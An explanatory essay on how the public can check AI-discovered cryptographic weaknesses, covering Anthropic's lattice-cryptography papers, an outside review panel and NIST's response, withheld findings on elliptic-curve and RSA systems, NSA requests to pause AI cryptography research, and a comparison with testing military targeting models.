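When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key while strangers may be listening. Most do this with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one yet, but spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, therefore published replacements in 2024. ML-KEM sets up secret keys, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which show who sent a message or released software.

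Both standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions. To read a message without the key, an attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. This is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds the best known methods would take far longer than the age of the universe.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, in which the grid repeats a pattern, so a short list of numbers can describe the whole grid. A typical ML-KEM public key is about 1,200 bytes, while a comparable system without the pattern needs more than 15,000. Cryptographers had long worried that the pattern might also give attackers a shortcut.

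One of Anthropic's papers describes such a shortcut for a quantum computer. In earlier attacks, the number of steps grows roughly exponentially with n, the size of each repeating block, so doubling n roughly doubles the exponent. In the new attack, the exponent grows only with (log₂ n)². Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises (log₂ n)² from 64 to 81, so the exponent increases by about 27%. Larger blocks therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

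ML-KEM and ML-DSA, however, keep n at 256 and reach higher security by using more blocks rather than larger ones, which also makes the new attack harder. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest versions. NIST meant the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as guessing a 128-bit key, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values. The new attack is thus much less effective against the current standards than the old ones are.

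The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems, particularly unstructured ones. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured, with ordinary computers.

### Who checked the papers

Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An official who distrusts the company can have someone else run the check. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one Anthropic announced, but that takes much less work than checking the proof by hand.

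To decide whether to install ML-KEM, a bank needs to know how practical the attack is as well as whether the theorem is correct. The panel, called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), worked out how much computation the attack would need against real keys, with some help from AI models. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the attack requires. Published estimates for breaking a common RSA key are in the billions of operations. The panel also advised users to choose the highest security level they can support and to design systems so that one scheme can quickly replace another.

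CIRG asked NIST to standardise more varied systems "even at some cost in efficiency". Deciding how much efficiency to give up for extra insurance is partly a value judgment, but NIST can reject that judgment and still use the panel's cost estimate. The panel also expects someone to improve the attack in the near future, a prediction that anyone will be able to check.

CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Most are professors, at universities including Stanford, MIT and the National University of Singapore. The group names no founder or chair. The day before the papers came out, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group had launched amid online rumours that AI had broken encryption. Anthropic had sent its results to several members on 16 November, so the company chose at least some of its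 first reviewers. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA and might want to defend them.

These worries are less serious because nobody had to rely on the panel. Any cryptographer who thought it was too lenient could read the same proofs and publish a more efficient attack. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits wrote his own explanation of the results a day later, and also concluded that they don't break lattice-based cryptography (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

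Outsiders know less about the attacks that Anthropic's models failed to find. "No improvement" could mean that a model searched for an afternoon or for three months. CIRG urged AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each system.

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It told organisations to move to those standards faster, but published no analysis with the statement. NIST had a reason to defend standards it had chosen, but it had chosen them after an eight-year public competition in which outsiders tried to break the candidates. In 2022 researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

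NIST has now publicly taken a position that a better attack could prove wrong, and Congress can call NIST's director to explain it. It is less certain whether NIST has enough experts. One official told CyberScoop that the agency's progress on encryption had come "in spite of" recent staff losses.

Anthropic told the US government about the lattice results before publishing them, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), though the exact date isn't public. There seems to be no public record of a briefing for Congress, though there may have been a private one. Whether Congress was briefed matters little, because any member's staff could read the papers on 30 November.

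### The discoveries that stayed secret

On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office jointly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In June President Trump had given agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems.

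*Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also urged a faster switch. None of them said publicly which systems were weak.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave a little more detail in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and unrelated to the lattice papers. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

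Experts had to guess at the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the NSA's new advice with its older recommendations. He inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", but thought RSA might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

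The security researcher Christopher Soghoian collected these reactions in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). He acknowledges that the people who know the answer are sworn to secrecy, and points out that NIST's expression of confidence seems to concern only the published lattice work. A hospital's head of computing, with no security clearance, can't tell whether Valsorda or Prince is right about RSA.

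### How far to trust the warning

Some evidence for the warning doesn't depend on the secret mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI say they now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which is expensive and disruptive. The warning also goes against one of the NSA's interests, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and its targets may now replace weak systems.

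Support from eight companies counts for less than it seems, since several of them may be relying on the same briefings. People are also suspicious of the NSA because of its past. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, NIST withdrew a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted and that cryptographers suspected of containing a backdoor. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the new weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

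For many organisations, a vague warning may still be enough to act on. Suppose, for illustration, that being caught with broken encryption would do a hospital 20 times as much harm as hurrying to replace it. Hurrying is then worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above 5%. But the hospital can't replace everything at once. If it uses RSA for patient records and elliptic curves for remote access, it needs to know which to fix first. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration can take important systems down.

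There is a strong case for keeping the method secret, because criminals could use a published attack before anyone had replaced the systems it breaks. A rival laboratory would know where to look if it learned even the name of a weak algorithm. The Franck Report made a similar argument in 1945, warning that other countries would race harder once they knew the bomb worked. But officials had already announced that weaknesses existed, and Valsorda published his inference the same day. After that, withholding the algorithm's name probably hindered hospitals more than foreign intelligence services.

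The companies might be able to prove a break without revealing how it works. Outsiders could generate a public key whose private key nobody knows, and ask a company to find it. If the company succeeded, everyone would know the attack was real. This wouldn't work for an attack that is faster than expected but still requires too much computation to run. In that case, officials could let several independent cryptographers examine the attack in secret and publish their names and verdict. Soghoian proposes something similar, in which cryptographers would be briefed and free to talk, and NIST rather than the NSA would speak for the government.

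Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. Sam Altman defended the government's right to make such decisions about code-breaking. Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research instead, since nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math".

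Altman is right that elected governments should have the final say on a security question this large. But an informal request from an intelligence agency is a poor way to exercise that authority. Reuters couldn't determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the effort to "a secret regulatory regime". Congress can't easily amend a rule it hasn't seen, and a court may have no order to review. The intelligence committees could question the NSA behind closed doors, but the public doesn't know whether they have.

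The lattice case also suited public checking because publication did little harm. The same was true in July, when Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). When its models found weaknesses in encryption that people rely on, the company and the government kept the details secret. The public therefore has better evidence about weaknesses that pose little immediate danger than about more urgent ones.

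### Why reliability in battle is harder to check

Anthropic's theorem is true or false no matter who checks it or where, but a targeting model's failure rate depends on the images, the operators and what the tester counts as a failure. A proof checker such as Lean can't settle disputes about any of those.

A cryptographer in Singapore could download the lattice papers and check them. Checking a targeting model requires the model, classified images from real missions, and reliable information about what was in each building. The vendor controls access to the model, and the Pentagon controls the images.

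Independent reviewers are also harder to find for military AI than for cryptography. Cryptographers build careers on breaking each other's systems, so a member of CIRG who found an efficient attack on ML-KEM would become famous. But an analyst who finds that a targeting model fails in snow probably works for the vendor or the command that uses it, and may break the law by publishing the result. There is good reason for this secrecy, since an enemy who knew about the flaw could move its missile launchers when it snowed.

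NIST could reassure the public about ML-KEM because it had published the full standard. The Pentagon has published no comparable standard for how often a targeting model may be wrong, so nobody can hold officials to one. It could at least set a maximum error rate before each test. Reviewers with security clearances and no stake in the model's sale could choose the test images, and the Pentagon could publish the reviewers' names and whether the model passed. The public would still have to trust the reviewers' judgment that the images resembled what the model would see in the next war.
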